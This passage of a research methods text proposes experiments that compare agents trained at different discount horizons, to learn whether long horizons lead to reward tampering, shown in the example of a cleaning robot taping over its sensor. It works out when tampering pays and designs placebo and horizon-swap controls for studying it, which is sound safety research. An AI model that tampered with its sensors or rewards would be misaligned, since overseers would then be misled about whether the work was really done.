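Experimenters can find out which actions each horizon rewards before they train any agents. They take one set of recorded episodes and calculate the credit for every action twice, once with each gamma. They don't have to choose a stopping point, and differences in skill can't affect the comparison because both calculations use the same episodes.

*ProCredit* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for language-model agents, using groups of successful attempts at the same task. The shortest attempt received the highest average credit per turn in 92 to 94 per cent of groups with gamma at 0.95, but in only 5 to 16 per cent of the same groups with gamma at 1.

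For example, if the only reward is 1 at the end of an attempt and gamma is 0.95, the average credit per turn is 0.93 for a four-turn attempt and 0.80 for a ten-turn attempt. With gamma at 1, it is 1 for both.

As expected from the scores, agents trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. When discounting applied only to the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter model gave intermediate results, while the length and success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts hardly changed.

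For the cleaning robot, suppose an honest robot earns 0.5 per step on average, and a robot that tapes its sensor earns nothing for four steps and then 1 per step. In a long episode, taping has the higher discounted return if gamma⁴ is above 0.5, so the training signal favours it when gamma is above about 0.84. An experimenter could use this calculation to choose horizons on either side of the threshold. It can't show whether either twin will learn to tamper, and it requires recorded episodes that include tampering, which a capable starting model might never produce.

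### Placebo tasks

In a placebo task, tampering has no delayed payoff, so patience gives the long twin no reason to do more of it. The digit-labelling task of Hilton and colleagues is a placebo for learning speed, but it gives the agent no way to tamper. A better placebo task would give the robot transparent tape, which it could wrap around the sensor without changing the reading. If the long twin still used the tape more often, the cause would be something other than the payoff, such as greater skill or more updates.

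Another control would give tampering an immediate reward. The robot could hold a cloth over the sensor, which would then read "clean" for that step only. Both horizons include that reward, so a short-horizon twin that covers the sensor can learn to tamper. If it doesn't tamper when the reward comes later, weak optimisation is a much less likely explanation.

| Payoff from tampering | Prediction if patience explains the gap | Prediction if the long twin is only better optimised |
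|---|---|---|
| None | No gap | A gap if tampering is a side effect of skill or updates |
| Immediate | Both tamper at similar rates | Long twin tampers more |
| Delayed | Long twin tampers more | Long twin tampers more |

An experimenter could subtract the placebo gap from the gap in the main task. If the twins differ by 35 percentage points with ordinary tape and 10 with transparent tape, 25 points remain. The subtraction assumes that learning speed affects tampering equally in both tasks, which may be wrong. If tampering has no payoff, both twins' rates could be too low to differ much. If it has an immediate payoff, both twins could soon tamper in every episode, so the experimenter would have to compare them before that happened.

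Another option is to leave the long twin's horizon alone and give its later payoff to another agent. Krueger and colleagues call this context swapping. They trained several agents in parallel and moved each one to a different copy of the environment at every step, so an agent that invested in one copy left before it could benefit. They designed it for a setting in which an outer process repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Such a process can reward foresight even when each agent has a gamma of 0. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, swapping cut far-sighted cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer process. But with ten agents and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

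If a long-horizon twin kept taping sensors after experimenters had given the benefit to other agents, patience would be a poor explanation for the taping. But this swap would also remove the twin's benefit from honest preparation, so the twin might get worse at cleaning too.

### Equalising how fast the twins learn

Experimenters could also change how fast the twins learn, so that both reach the same skill after the same number of updates. If the long twin learns more slowly because its updates are noisier, experimenters could give it larger batches.

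The false gaps in the invented Worlds A and C would then disappear under both stopping rules, because the twins would have equal skill and the same number of updates throughout. World B would still be a problem at equal task reward, because the long twin earns some of its reward by cheating.

It would be best to choose the batch sizes on a placebo task, because adjusting them on the main task could select settings that make the twins tamper more or less. A larger batch doesn't correct biased value estimates and can't help a short twin whose rewards come too late to count. To check whether the long twin's extra experience matters, the experimenter could instead repeat the comparison with a smaller batch for the faster twin. This is another proposal, since Hilton and colleagues worked out the effect of batch size for a task with no target behaviour.

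### Swapping the horizons midway

The twins could swap horizons partway through training, for example after 400 steps. Each model would keep the skill and updates it already has. If patience drives tampering, tampering should then rise in the model switched to the long horizon and fall in the one switched to the short horizon. If tampering depended only on skill or updates, as in Worlds A and C, it would keep rising in both.

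No published experiment appears to have swapped the horizons of a pair of agents. The closest is the unlearning test in Camera Dropbox, but it went in only one direction and used approval.

A fall in tampering would be stronger evidence than no change. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour. If the robot would earn nothing by cleaning during the four steps that taping takes, a short horizon gives it no reason to start taping but no reason to stop either. The test therefore works best when cleaning earns reward during those steps. Even then, tampering could persist, because a model that tapes its sensor in every episode may never try anything else.

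The swap can disturb training. A value estimate learned at a gamma of 0.9 can be ten times too small at 0.99, so the first updates after the swap may be poor. Experimenters could include control runs that reset the value estimates at the same step but leave the horizon unchanged.

### A protocol for comparing twins

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these designs with the three usual comparisons. Before training, experimenters should write down:

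- the two horizons, and a calculation or a set of rescored episodes showing that the target behaviour pays at only one of them
- the test for the target behaviour, and a skill test in which that behaviour is impossible
- the number of runs per horizon, the unit of training and the step at which both twins stop
- the target task reward, and at least two target skill levels
- the tuning method, the placebo task, and how far they will extend both twins if skill is still rising at the end

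Comparing agents at a single skill level can be misleading. In the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, the outer process changed users less than ordinary training did when the recommender's accuracy was low, and changed them more only when accuracy was above 60 per cent.

Each run should save the starting model, regular checkpoints, the first checkpoint that reaches each target, and the models before and after the learning rate falls. The saved files should include the value estimates and the optimiser's internal state, because without them nobody can extend a run or swap its horizon cleanly. Experimenters should then test the saved models on fresh episodes and report:

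| Comparison | What to report |
|---|---|
| Equal steps | Target behaviour, skill and task reward for every run, including failed ones, with updates, interactions and compute |
| Equal task reward | The share of runs that reached the target, the updates each one needed, and the skill and target behaviour measured again |
| Whole curves | Each run's target behaviour against steps and against skill, over the range that both twins reach, with uncertainty based on the number of runs |
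| Placebo task | The same measurements as in the main task, and the gap that remains without a delayed payoff |
| Varied delay or swapped horizons | The horizon at which the behaviour appears for each delay, or the change in each twin after the swap |
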